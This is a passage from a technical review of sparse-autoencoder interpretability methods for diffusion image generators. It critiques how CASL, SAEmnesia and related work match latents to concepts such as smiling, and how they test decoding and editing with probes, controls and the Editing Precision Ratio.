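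The latent still determines where the shift applies and how strong it is there. A latent that is active only around the mouth confines the shift to those positions, whatever its column contains. That alone might prevent many side effects, so a clean edit doesn't show that the latent represents smiling.

He and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would help settle whether the concept is in the latent or in the trained column. The first is to steer the top-ranked latent along its decoder direction instead of wᵢ, which should also add a smile if the latent represents smiling. The second is to train a column with the same loss for a random latent that is active on the same part of the face, then compare the edits. If the random latent works equally well, the concept is in the column.

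### Problems with ranking by weight

He and colleagues rank latents by the absolute values of the entries in W_Δ. But each latent has 512 entries, and the paper doesn't explain how to combine them into one number. The choice can change the ranking. For example, with four entries instead of 512, a column of (3, 0, 0, 0) ranks above (2, 2, 2, 2) by largest entry (3 versus 2), but below it by Euclidean length (3 versus 4).

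The size of the weights also depends on the scale of the latent. Suppose an SAE's encoder produces values twice as large for one latent, and that latent's decoder direction is half as long. The reconstruction is the same and the latent responds to the same images, but a column of W_Δ half as long now produces the same edit, so the latent falls in the ranking. Surkov and colleagues avoid this by giving every decoder direction a length of one. The paper by He and colleagues describes no such step. Multiplying the length of each column by the latent's typical activation would remove the dependence on scale. In the three-latent example, this would reverse the order by weight for neutral faces, putting C first and A last.

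The map also has many weights for the amount of supervision. W_Δ has a column of 512 numbers for each of the 65,536 latents, so 1,000 images and one pair of phrases have to determine about 33.6 million weights for each concept. He and colleagues assume that a concept's direction combines only a few basic directions, but their loss has no penalty that favours a map with few non-zero columns. Very different maps might produce nearly the same edits, and the top-ranked latent could depend on the random starting weights. Training the map several times and comparing the top latents would test this, but the paper doesn't include such a check.

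### The losses of SAEmnesia

SAEmnesia (Cassano and colleagues, September 2025) and CASL (He and colleagues, January 2026) both align SAE latents in diffusion models with human-defined concepts. He and colleagues describe CASL as the first method to do this, to their knowledge, but SAEmnesia appeared four months earlier.

SAEmnesia is designed to make concepts easy to remove, which is simplest if each concept has one latent. Cassano and colleagues use the same 20 objects and 50 styles as Cywiński and Deja. They generate images from 80 prompts per object, along with versions of those prompts that add a style, and record the activations of one cross-attention block at all 50 denoising steps. They label each activation with the object and style in its prompt.

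They start from an SAE that someone has already trained without labels and assign each concept to the latent with the highest score, using Cywiński and Deja's formula. The score varies between steps, and the paper doesn't specify how 50 scores lead to one choice. Nor does the rule prevent two concepts from choosing the same latent. Training then continues with a longer loss:

L = L_SAE + β · (L_assign + η · L_decorr) + λ · L₁

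L_SAE is the usual loss, which penalizes reconstruction error and keeps latents from dying. The other terms are new, and a search over 27 combinations gave their weights as β = 3, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01.

The assignment loss makes a concept's latent respond to its concept. If an activation has the label "dogs" and the dog latent has the value v before TopK, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−v))

The loss for a latent with response v is 0.69 at v = 0, 0.13 at v = 2, and below 0.01 at v = 5. A strong response therefore lowers the loss substantially, but an even stronger one lowers it little further. If an activation has two labels, such as "dogs" and "cubism", the loss is the average for the two corresponding latents.

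The decorrelation loss separates object latents from style latents. For each of the 1,000 pairs of an object latent and a style latent, it computes the correlation between their values across a batch, then averages these correlations. If the dog latent tends to rise with the cubism latent, the loss increases. The average keeps each correlation's sign, so −0.3 cancels +0.3, and the loss keeps decreasing as correlations fall below zero.

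The L1 term lowers the values of all latents, but it doesn't by itself put a concept into one latent, because two latents with the same decoder direction and a value of 1 each get the same total penalty as one latent with a value of 2. When the penalties are equal, the assignment loss favours the assigned latent. But no term directly penalises other latents for responding to dogs, so exclusivity is at best an indirect result.

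The training worked as intended for flowers. The highest score of any latent rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and the other latents stayed far below it. A score of 0.04 is above the average share of an active latent, which is about 3 percent of the total activation because this SAE allows 32 active latents. The plots for buildings, rabbits and the sea also show one clear peak. However, Cassano and colleagues measured these scores on the prompts that supplied the training labels, and a latent could score lower on prompts with different wording.

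The weight of the assignment loss has to stay moderate. With β = 10, the generator produced completely white images, presumably because the SAE no longer reconstructed the activations well enough. Supervision also slowed training from 71 to 385 milliseconds per step.

### When the concept is absent

A standard loss for a yes-or-no label is log(1 + e^(−v)) when the concept is present and log(1 + e^v) when it is absent. SAEmnesia uses only the first expression, so on a picture of a cat, the assignment loss doesn't depend on the dog latent. Raising the dog latent's bias is a simple way to make it respond more to dogs, but this also makes it respond more to cats, bridges and everything else.

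Other terms work against this. The L1 penalty applies to every picture, and a latent that is active in the wrong place will usually make the reconstruction worse. The flower scores suggest that these pressures can be enough, because a latent with the same share of activation on all pictures would score zero. Similar objects are a harder case. Cassano and colleagues counted the denoising steps at which cats and dogs shared their most active latent, and they compared several versions of the loss:

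| Supervision | Labels | Removal benchmark, average (%) | Steps with a shared cat–dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Cywiński and Deja) | none | 82.3 | 10 |
| Softmax over all latents | objects | 79.9 | 0 |
| Assignment | objects | 85.6 | 3 |
| Assignment | objects and styles | 89.8 | 14 |
| Assignment and decorrelation | objects and styles | 91.5 | 10 |
| Assignment after TopK | objects and styles | 85.5 | 0 |

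The benchmark average combines success at removing an object with success at keeping everything else. Adding style labels raised it by about four points, and adding decorrelation raised it by almost two more. SAEmnesia is Cassano and colleagues' name for the version with both additions. It still shares a latent between cats and dogs at 10 of the 50 steps, as many as the SAE without supervision. Decorrelation couldn't have prevented this, because it compares objects only with styles, not with other objects. Training the same version from scratch instead of fine-tuning it reduced the overlap to 3 steps and gave an average of 90.9 percent.

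The softmax version penalises a latent for responding when its concept is absent. Its loss falls as the assigned latent's value rises relative to all the others, so a dog latent that is active on a cat increases the loss. The overlap disappeared, but the benchmark average was lower than with no supervision. Image quality was also worse, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) of 155, compared with 111 for SAEmnesia. A likely reason is that the loss pushes the cat latent above every other latent, including those that the picture needs for its background and style. A milder loss could penalise only the other assigned latents, but Cassano and colleagues list no version that does this.

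The labels are a further weakness, because every position in an image gets the labels of the whole prompt. If a dog fills a quarter of the picture, the other three quarters of its positions are also labelled "dogs", and the assignment loss rewards the dog latent for responding to background such as grass. This is partly justified, since attention layers spread information about the dog to other positions, but it could produce a latent that detects prompts about dogs instead of the places where a dog appears. The generated image may also differ from what the prompt describes, which would make some labels wrong for the whole image.

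Cassano and colleagues offer some evidence against the worst case, though only for two objects. In their heatmaps for buildings and rabbits, the assigned latent covers the object more completely and consistently than the best latent did before supervision. The assignment loss could also be restricted to positions inside the object, using the outlines that Baker uses to score latents.

### How far the supervision reaches

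To add a concept to CASL, someone writes two phrases and trains another map for a few minutes, without image labels. He et al. did this for 21 combinations of concept and dataset, from eyeglasses to sleepy dogs. The main restriction is that CLIP has to represent the difference between the phrases well, which is more likely for "smiling" than for a subtle property of light or composition.

SAEmnesia has a closed vocabulary. Its main version covers 70 concepts, and adding another properly requires retraining the SAE. As a shortcut, Cassano and colleagues suggest computing the scores for the new concept and using the best latent as it is. This is the same search that Cywiński and Deja use, and it involves no supervision for the new concept. To test whether the training helps with concepts outside the vocabulary, Cassano and colleagues supervised the SAE on half of the styles and then used it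 to remove the other half. The benchmark average was 73.8 percent, only slightly above the 72.3 percent for Cywiński and Deja's method.

Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties with vocabularies of 20,000 concepts or more, both in the number of latents needed and in keeping similar concepts apart. An SAE of the size that Cywiński and Deja used has 20,480 latents, so assigning one to each of 20,000 concepts would leave only 480 for anything outside the vocabulary.

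Someone also has to decide what counts as one concept. In a separate experiment on nudity, the labelled prompts were "naked man" and "naked woman", and SAEmnesia needed two latents to suppress nudity well. Cassano and colleagues attribute the need for two latents to the two prompts and to the uneven amount of such content in the training data.

### Fixing the concepts before training

A third design avoids searching for latents. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gives each concept its own block of 10 latents before training. It applies this method to the vectors that represent the prompt in Stable Diffusion 3.5, not to activations inside the image network.

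For a prompt about a blond girl with a gun, the blocks for "blond hair" and "gun" contain learned numbers, and all blocks for absent concepts contain zeros. The numbers in a block are the same for every prompt that mentions its concept. Training adjusts these numbers and the decoder until the decoder's output is close to the prompt's actual vector, which has about 1.3 million entries. The method uses no encoder or L1 penalty because the list of concepts in each prompt determines which latents are zero. Training on about 1,500 prompts took 12 minutes.

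This design removes the problem of latents that respond when their concept is absent, but only because the labels set those latents to zero. Without an encoder, the method can't detect which concepts a new prompt contains. El Harzli and colleagues describe an optional encoder, but they multiply its output by a mask of zeros and ones that also comes from the labels. The reading claim therefore doesn't apply to it.

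Assigning each concept a fixed block doesn't guarantee that the block represents only that concept. If every training prompt with a boat also mentions water, and "water" isn't on the concept list, the boat block has to represent both. Two prompts with the same listed concepts also get the same reconstruction, even if they differ in other ways.

El Harzli and colleagues tested whether the blocks work in new combinations. They left certain pairings out of the training prompts, such as blond hair with blue eyes in a given scene, and then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair. The hair colour changed in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that other parts of the picture sometimes changed too. Because the edit changes the text input, it is close to rewriting the prompt and reveals little about how the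 image network itself represents blond hair.

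## Tests of whether a concept can be read from a few latents

To test whether the activity of a few latents shows that a concept such as smiling is present, researchers take images that people have labelled for the concept and encode the generator's activations with the SAE. They pick the k latents they think represent the concept and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those latents alone. They then score the probe on images it wasn't trained on. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could itself learn to recognise smiles from latents that only describe edges and shadows.

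### Accuracy with one to sixteen latents

He and colleagues ran this test on the latents that CASL ranks highest for a concept, out of 65,536. Their probe is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns a weight for each latent and compares the weighted sum of the latents' values with a threshold. With a single latent, this amounts to choosing a cut-off value. For each concept they used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative samples, so guessing would be right half the time. They trained the probe on 80 percent of the samples and tested it on the other 20 percent.

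| Concept | 1 latent | 2 latents | 4 latents | 8 latents | 16 latents | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.671 | 0.755 | 0.851 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.934 |
| Big nose | 0.675 | 0.694 | 0.736 | 0.771 | 0.818 | 0.768 |
| Young | 0.655 | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.797 | 0.855 | 0.826 |
| No beard | 0.757 | 0.825 | 0.851 | 0.891 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| Blond hair | 0.677 | 0.750 | 0.843 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.914 |

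The paper's text describes all five probes with sixteen latents as near-perfect, with accuracies above 0.93, but its table supports this only for smiling and blond hair. Accuracy is 0.818 for big nose, 0.855 for young and 0.929 for no beard.

The probe that uses only the top latent for smiling has an accuracy of 0.671. It gets about 132 of 400 test samples wrong, compared with 200 for guessing, so the latent carries some information about smiling. But if it were active exactly when a person smiles, the probe would almost always be right. Noise in the images can't explain the errors, because the sixteen-latent probe uses activations from the same denoising steps and gets only about 3 of 400 wrong.

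Quite different latents could have an accuracy of 0.671. A latent active on 34 percent of smiling faces and no neutral faces would reach it, and so would one active on 67 percent of smiling faces and 33 percent of neutral faces. The first might represent one kind of smile, such as a smile with visible teeth, while the second probably represents something that tends to accompany smiles. Separate error rates for smiling and neutral faces would distinguish the two.

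He et al. interpret the rise in accuracy from one latent to sixteen as a sign that the extra latents add complementary information. That would fit a concept split over several latents. But CASL doesn't rank latents by how well they detect smiles, so the best detector could be ranked eleventh, for example, and accuracy would jump once the probe included it. Scoring each of the sixteen latents separately would show whether any of them detects smiles well on its own.

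The result of 0.993 for smiling is surprisingly high. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier that He and colleagues trained on about 163,000 labelled celebrity photographs for a different experiment. This figure averages the accuracies on photographs with and without the attribute, so it is comparable with a balanced test. They also trained three other image classifiers, and none exceeded 93.7 percent on smiling. It would be odd if smiles could be detected more accurately from sixteen numbers from a noisy image than by a large network given the clean photograph.

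The SVM's photographs may have been easier, with fewer ambiguous expressions. Its training and test data may also have overlapped, because each photograph supplied activations at 50 denoising steps and the paper doesn't specify whether all 50 stayed on the same side of the split. A linear probe with only sixteen weights can hardly memorise photographs, but overlap could matter much more if the probe had separate inputs for each of the 64 positions or 50 steps. The paper doesn't describe how He and colleagues combined them.

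### Reconstruction error and sparsity

He and colleagues also present reconstruction quality and sparsity as "indicators of interpretability". They trained SAEs of six sizes on the same kind of activations:

| Latents | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity | Latents above threshold (%) | Latents above threshold (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.0927 | 0.965 | 6.32 | about 520 |
| 16,384 | 0.0539 | 0.980 | 3.54 | about 580 |
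| 32,768 | 0.0319 | 0.988 | 1.87 | about 610 |
| 65,536 | 0.0191 | 0.993 | 1.08 | about 710 |
| 131,072 | 0.0094 | 0.996 | 0.70 | about 920 |
| 262,144 | 0.0056 | 0.998 | 0.39 | about 1,020 |

The share of latents above the threshold, used as the measure of sparsity, falls by a factor of 16 from the smallest SAE to the largest. That share multiplied by the number of latents, shown in the last column, roughly doubles. The larger SAEs look sparser because they have many more latents that are rarely or never active, even though the number of regularly active latents rises.

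Even a better measure of sparsity wouldn't measure alignment. Suppose an SAE has one latent for smiles and one for beards, so a smiling man with a beard activates both. A second SAE has latents for "smile with beard", "smile without beard" and "beard without smile". Both can reconstruct the activations exactly, and the second is sparser because no face activates more than one latent. But the second has no single latent for smiling. If half the smiling people have beards, its best latent activates on only half the smiling faces, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 on a balanced test. An SAE can therefore score better on both of He and colleagues' indicators while its latents become harder to match with concepts.

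### One latent compared with all of them

SAEmnesia retrains an SAE so that an assigned latent responds to each concept, which should make a concept easier to read from a single latent. Cassano and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new activation the most common label among the labelled activations closest to it. They repeated the test across the denoising process and averaged the results over 20 objects. At most steps, the classifier was almost as accurate with only the top-scoring latent for each object as with all latents.

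They conclude that supervision has concentrated the information about each object in one latent. This is plausible, but the full code may be a weak baseline for this type of classifier. Each code has 32 active latents. If one represents the dog and the other 31 represent the style and background, the closest codes may come from other pictures in the same style rather than from pictures of other dogs. One latent could then match the full code even if much of the information about dogs is in other latents. A linear probe on the full code would be a stronger baseline because it could ignore the irrelevant latents.

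The test also included randomly selected latents. These are a weak baseline because only 32 of 20,480 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is active on one in 640 activations. The test didn't include the SAE before supervision, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

The highest latent score for flowers, which rose to 0.04 with supervision, can be used to compare the two SAEs, but it can't be converted into an accuracy because it is based on averages. A latent that supplied 40 percent of the activation on one flower picture in ten, and was otherwise inactive, would also score about 0.04, even though it would miss the other nine pictures.

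### The choice of layer

A concept that is hard to read from a few latents in one layer may be easier to read in another. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained k-sparse autoencoders (TopK SAEs) on activations from different layers and denoising steps. They worked mainly with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using real photographs and an empty prompt. Unlike the other SAEs in this report, theirs take the average activation over all positions as input, so each photograph has one code.

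At t = 25 out of 1,000, when the image contains very little noise, latents in different layers responded to different kinds of concepts. On photographs of cats and dogs, latents in the second upsampling block often responded to a single breed, such as Persian cats or Newfoundland dogs, while the bottleneck latents grouped animals by pose or setting, such as lying on a blanket. On Caltech-101, which has more varied objects, the bottleneck latents corresponded to classes such as elephants and sailing ships, while the second upsampling block had latents for sketches and white backgrounds.

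Kim and colleagues measured this with label purity. For each of the 1,000 most active latents, they took the ten images that activated it most and calculated the standard deviation of their class labels. On the pet photographs, the standard deviation was 9.48 for the bottleneck, 9.90 for the first upsampling block, and lowest for the second. On Caltech-101, labels were much purer for the bottleneck than for the first upsampling block, with standard deviations of 9.35 and 15.65.

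If the labels are class numbers, as this description suggests, the measure depends on the order in which the classes are numbered. Five images from breed 1 and five from breed 2 have a standard deviation of 0.5. Replacing breed 2 with breed 37 raises it to 18, even though the set is still an equal mix of two breeds. Random labels from the 37 breeds would give about 10.7, so the bottleneck's 9.48 is not far from random. Counting how many of the ten images belong to the most common class would avoid this problem.

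Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o to assess the top images for 100 latents per layer. It classified 47 percent of the latents in the second upsampling block as fine-grained, compared with 25 percent in the bottleneck. They warn that these classifications are noisy and depend heavily on the wording of the instructions.

In *Revelio*, Kim and colleagues trained a small convolutional classifier on the full activations of each layer, without the SAE. This measures how much information about the classes a layer contains, not whether a few latents contain it. On Caltech-101, the classifier did slightly better with the second upsampling block than with the bottleneck, even though the bottleneck had purer latents.

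CASL uses only the bottleneck, at much noisier steps. Its weaker results for big noses could therefore come from the layer or the steps rather than the SAE. Running the same probe on latents from an upsampling block would help separate these explanations.

### Controls for a decoding result

He and colleagues compare their probes only with guessing. A probe can beat guessing for reasons unrelated to the chosen latents, so a decoding result needs several other comparisons.

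Comparing the selected latents with random ones shows how much the selection matters. A concept like blond hair affects a large part of the picture, so many latents that respond to colour or brightness may contain some information about it. If sixteen random latents reach 0.90, the selected ones' 0.938 is less impressive. The random latents should be active about as often as the selected ones. In CASL's SAE, this means drawing them mostly from the 700 or so above the threshold, since the others would rarely give the probe any information.

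Comparing latents with raw activations shows what the SAE contributes. A probe on all 512 numbers of the bottleneck activation estimates how much a linear classifier can read from the layer. If this probe reaches 0.95 and one latent reaches 0.67, most of the readable information is outside that latent. A second probe uses the best sixteen individual neurons, chosen on the training images. If it does as well as a probe on sixteen latents, the SAE hasn't made the concept easier to find.

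Training a second SAE on the same data from different random starting weights shows whether the result depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern in "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features", a paper cited in *Concept-SAE* (2025). For a practical smile detector, similar accuracy from both SAEs may be enough. But if someone claims to have found the generator's own unit for smiling, the second SAE should contain a latent that has nearly the same decoder direction and responds to the same faces. CASL needs this check for both the SAE and the map that ranks the latents.

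To test whether the generator's training made the concept readable, researchers can train an SAE on a U-Net with random weights and repeat the whole procedure. Networks with random weights still pass on a good deal of information about colour and layout, so a probe might detect blond hair from their activations fairly well. To test whether training the SAE made any difference, researchers can use an untrained SAE on the normal generator.

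### Matching latents with human annotations

The most thorough use of such controls comes from outside image generation. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested SAEs on the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2. They used the generator FLUX.2 only to edit the test images.

They used bird photographs that people had annotated for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They treat each latent as either on or off and compare it with the annotations using the F₁ score:

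F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision P is the share of images activating the latent that have the attribute, and recall R is the share of images with the attribute that activate the latent. Suppose 100 birds have striped breasts, and a latent is active on 40 of them and on 10 birds without stripes. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F₁ is 0.53. If a second latent is active on 40 different striped birds and 10 different birds without stripes, the two together have a precision, recall and F₁ of 0.8.

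Klotz and colleagues search for such groups step by step. They choose the latent that best matches the attribute, remove the images it covers, and look for the latent that best matches the rest, stopping when the group's F₁ no longer improves. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents did. When they allowed up to 20 latents, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. Simply taking the ten latents with the best individual scores worked badly, because they tended to repeat each other. For one SAE with 256 latents, this gave a score of 0.08, compared with 0.34 for the stepwise search. (Both figures are improvements over an untrained SAE.)

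A latent can match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. One latent matched "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They used FLUX.2 to remove an object, such as an umbrella, from a scene in 2,534 pairs and to change a feature of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, in 2,933 pairs. People checked all the object pairs but only some of the bird pairs. Klotz and colleagues estimate that about 10 percent of the unchecked bird edits are faulty.

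Their TAPAScore (targeted attribute perturbation alignment score) measures how the matched latents respond when the image is edited. If the edit removes an umbrella, the score is 1 if the umbrella latents were active before and are all inactive afterwards, 0 if nothing changes, and −1 if they become active. For birds, the edit replaces one feature with another, and the score adds the responses to both. Because the test changes the image and observes the latents, it supports the claim that a concept can be read from the latents, but not that it can be written through them. It is still stronger evidence than a match, because a latent for tennis, rather than for the ball, should stay active when only the ball disappears.

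Klotz and colleagues ran the tests on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Without training, the TAPAScore dropped to almost zero and the matching scores fell clearly. Some established measures failed this check, including the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It barely distinguished trained SAEs from random activations. Surkov and colleagues used a similar measure for SDXL Turbo but did not compare the results with an untrained SAE.

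The untrained SAE's matching scores rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger dictionary contains more accidental matches. Klotz and colleagues subtract this baseline from their matching scores. SAEs for image generators often have 20,000 latents or more, so searching them for the best match to a concept is likely to produce even more accidental matches.

The SAEs compared less well with the raw-activation control. On the bird attributes, every type of SAE scored well below a linear probe on the original CLIP vectors. Much of what the encoder represents about a bird could therefore be read from those vectors, but not from one to three latents.

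They also found that alignment can worsen as reconstruction improves. On the everyday scenes, larger SAEs reconstructed the vectors better, but with CLIP, the TAPAScore of two of the four SAE types fell once the dictionary exceeded about 512 to 1,024 latents. A third type declined only at 4,096, and the fourth kept improving up to 2,048. With DINOv2, the decline was mild. The best size evidently depends on the encoder and the type of SAE, so these results don't imply that CASL's 65,536 latents are too many.

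Researchers could run the same test on a diffusion model by converting both images in each edited pair to noise with DDIM inversion and comparing the latents at each denoising step. They would also need pairs of identical images that differ only in inversion error, because a latent that responds to this error could be mistaken for one that responds to the edit.

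## Tests that change one latent and measure the edited image

A probe can detect smiles from a latent that has no effect on the picture. To test whether a latent does affect the picture, researchers change it while the generator is running and examine the resulting image.

Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for a 2024 workshop on safe generative AI. They used an SAE to find directions in h-space and showed that changing a single latent at a single denoising step was enough to change the finished image in a meaningful way. This is encouraging, because the remaining steps could have undone the change. But a meaningful change can involve more than one attribute. A latent that adds a smile might also make the person look older and change their hair, so tests also need to measure the rest of the image.

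He and colleagues took such measurements in the third stage of CASL, which they call CASL-Steer.

### How CASL-Steer edits a portrait

He and colleagues start with a real photograph, use DDIM inversion to compute its starting noise, and then run the generator forward again. During the noisier half of the process, they add the top-ranked latent's shift, α · sᵢ · wᵢ, to the bottleneck activation. Below t = 500, the sampler runs normally. In the formula, sᵢ is the latent's activation and wᵢ is its column in the learned map W_Δ.

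He et al. compare the edited image with the original photograph rather than with an image generated from the same noise without the shift, so their measurements also include inversion error.

He and colleagues give two different accounts of how often CASL-Steer applies the shift. In the main text, it injects the shift "once during the DDIM sampling process". In the appendix, it applies a shift at every step from t = 999 to t = 500, or roughly 50 steps, and the effects add up. The appendix is probably right, since it gives the step size and explains how the code inserts the shift.

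If the shift occurs at only one step, some of the large α for smiling, 128, may compensate for the 49 steps without a shift rather than for a small contribution by the top latent.

The appendix also gives the shift as W_Δ applied to the whole code, without selecting latents. According to the main text, the comparison with other methods uses only the top-ranked latent.

### The Editing Precision Ratio

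A good smile edit should change the smile a lot and everything else very little. He et al. combine both requirements in one number, the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR). They run an image classifier on the photograph x and the edited image x′ and compare its scores for each attribute.

For the target attribute, they take the absolute difference between the two scores and average it over all N images:

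Δ_target = (1/N) · Σ |f(x′) − f(x)|

They calculate the same average for each of the other attributes, then average those results to get Δ_other. The EPR is the ratio of the two:

EPR = Δ_target / (Δ_other + 0.00000001)

The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. The portraits come from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, so there are 39 other attributes for each target.

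The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. Once the classifier is confident, even a large increase in the logit barely changes the probability. Measured in logits, raising a score from 0 to 3 counts the same as raising it from 3 to 6, but the first change raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95 and the second adds less than 0.05.

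Suppose an edit changes the smile score by 2.0 and the other scores by 0.5 on average. Its EPR is 2.0 / 0.5 = 4. Three very different edits get the same result:

| Edit | Change in smile score | Average change in the other 39 scores | EPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a smile | +2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Removes a smile | −2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Adds a smile, a hundred times more weakly | +0.02 | 0.005 | 4 |
| Adds a smile and makes the person look like the other sex | +2.0 | 0.5 (10 for one score, 0.25 for each of the rest) | 4 |

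The second edit scores 4 because the formula uses absolute changes. The formula would also give 4 to an edit that added a smile to half the faces and removed one from the other half. Averaging the signed changes in the target score would detect both problems.

The third edit is too weak to see, but its EPR doesn't show this because the ratio cancels out the edit's size. With real photographs, inversion error limits this problem because it changes the scores even without an edit. As an edit gets weaker, its EPR approaches that of a plain reconstruction. Still, readers can't tell how strong an edit was from its EPR without Δ_target.

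Averaging over 39 attributes can hide a large unintended change. In the fourth edit, the score for one attribute changes five times as much as the smile score, but the average change is only 0.5. Reporting the largest unintended change alongside the average would reveal it.

EPR can also be too strict, because it counts changes in other attributes as side effects even when the edit should cause them. A smile raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, and the 40 labels include "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open". Turning brown hair blond has to lower the score for "brown hair", and adding a full beard affects "goatee", "mustache" and "sideburns".

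Comparing EPRs between concepts is risky too, because the logits for different attributes have no common scale. If a classifier's smile logits were twice as large, its yes-or-no decisions would stay the same, but the EPR for smiling would double. Dividing each change by the normal spread of that attribute's logits would solve this.

### Results on CelebA-HQ

He and colleagues tested five attributes on 32 randomly chosen portraits each. They compared CASL-Steer with five editing methods:

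- BoundaryDiffusion pushes the generator's activations along a direction found with CLIP.
- Asyrp adds a learned shift to the bottleneck, without an SAE.
- Concept Sliders trains a small set of extra weights for each concept.
- MasaCtrl reuses the original picture's self-attention to preserve its structure.
- SwiftEdit makes the edit in one denoising step, guided by text and an automatic mask.

They also reconstructed the portraits without editing them, to measure how much inversion alone changes the scores. CASL-Steer had the highest EPR for all five attributes:

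| Attribute | CASL-Steer | Best other method | Reconstruction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.465 ± 2.319 | 3.359 ± 2.064 (SwiftEdit) | 0.679 ± 0.289 |
| Big nose | 1.060 ± 0.608 | 1.035 ± 0.775 (Concept Sliders) | 0.207 ± 0.280 |
| Young | 1.817 ± 1.117 | 1.685 ± 1.220 (Asyrp) | 0.773 ± 0.619 |
| Beards | 2.161 ± 1.080 | 2.059 ± 1.541 (MasaCtrl) | 0.763 ± 0.669 |
| Blond hair | 1.386 ± 1.213 | 1.302 ± 1.014 (SwiftEdit) | 0.110 ± 0.032 |

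The paper doesn't define the ± values. If they are standard deviations across the 32 portraits, the lead over SwiftEdit on smiling is about twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence of a difference. The leads on the other four attributes are smaller than half a standard error, so a different method could easily have come first on another 32 portraits. Comparing the methods portrait by portrait might give a clearer answer, but the paper reports only averages.

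The result for big noses is also weak in absolute terms. An EPR of 1.060 means the score for "big nose" changed only about 6 percent more than the average score for everything else. The SAE may not have a latent for big noses, but CASL would still return a top-ranked latent because it ranks whatever latents the SAE has. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the concepts users want are often absent from an SAE. Its method prunes latents of little use and adds units for a list of chosen concepts. Across vision-language models and image generators, this improved interpretability by 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent.

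He and colleagues report three other measures. CLIP-Score measures how similar the edited image is to a text description of the target attribute. LPIPS compares the original and edited images using the internal features of an image network, and a lower value means a smaller visible difference. ArcFace similarity uses a face-recognition network to estimate how well the edit preserves the person's identity. In each cell below, the first number is for CASL-Steer and the second is for the best of the other five methods.

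| Attribute | CLIP-Score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | ArcFace (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.192 / 0.204 | 0.243 / 0.251 | 0.566 / 0.564 |
| Big nose | 0.159 / 0.200 | 0.191 / 0.208 | 0.761 / 0.545 |
| Young | 0.206 / 0.211 | 0.305 / 0.258 | 0.387 / 0.646 |
| Beards | 0.211 / 0.206 | 0.233 / 0.257 | 0.562 / 0.550 |
| Blond hair | 0.170 / 0.186 | 0.221 / 0.227 | 0.686 / 0.547 |

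CASL-Steer changes the image least and preserves identity best on every attribute except "young". There, BoundaryDiffusion changes the image less, and both BoundaryDiffusion and Concept Sliders preserve identity better. Some loss of identity is natural when a face becomes younger, but Concept Sliders loses much less, with a similarity of 0.646 against 0.387. (It may also have made people less young, since its CLIP-Score is only 0.184.)

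Adding a smile with CASL-Steer lowers the ArcFace similarity to 0.566, from 0.943 for reconstruction alone. This suggests that identity changes more than He and colleagues imply when they describe it as largely unchanged in their edited portraits.

A method can score well on LPIPS and ArcFace by barely changing the image. The big-nose edit has an LPIPS of 0.191, close to the 0.169 for reconstruction alone, and raises the CLIP-Score only from 0.140 to 0.159. MasaCtrl has the highest CLIP-Score for big noses but an ArcFace similarity of just 0.200, which suggests that it often draws a different person. A fair comparison would adjust each method to change the target attribute by the same amount, then compare the side effects.

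The results were similar for churches and dogs, where He and colleagues tested four concepts each, including Gothic churches and sleepy dogs. CASL-Steer had the lowest LPIPS of the six editing methods for all eight concepts but the highest CLIP-Score for only two, wooden churches and puppies. These datasets lack reliable attribute labels, so the paper reports no EPR for them.

### Stronger edits and more latents

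He and colleagues also varied the strength α and the number of latents they changed. When they changed only the top-ranked latent, the EPR stayed about the same over a wide range of strengths for most concepts. For smiling, a higher α increased the changes in both the smile score and the other scores, but the ratio between these changes hardly moved. They interpret this as evidence that the latent is semantically pure.

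A constant EPR is weak evidence of purity, because it shows only that the target change and the side effects grow in proportion. If doubling α doubles a target change of 2.0 and an average side effect of 0.5, the EPR stays at 4. An edit that changed the smile and everything else equally would also have a constant EPR, of 1. The purity of the edit depends on how high the EPR is. The flat curve is more useful as evidence about α. He and colleagues chose α by eye, and a somewhat different choice would probably have given a similar EPR.

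When He and colleagues changed several latents for smiling at once, the EPR fell as α rose. It also fell as they added latents at a fixed α. They conclude that the additional latents introduce unrelated properties, and that editing one latent is best.

This could be true, but a longer shift could produce the same result. Every selected latent gets the full multiplier α. If 16 latents contribute equally, the total shift is 16 times as long as with one latent when their columns point in the same direction, and four times as long when the columns are at right angles to each other. A shift that large might distort the whole face and change every score, even if each latent relates only to smiling. Lowering α with each added latent, so that the smile always changes by the same amount, would distinguish the two explanations.

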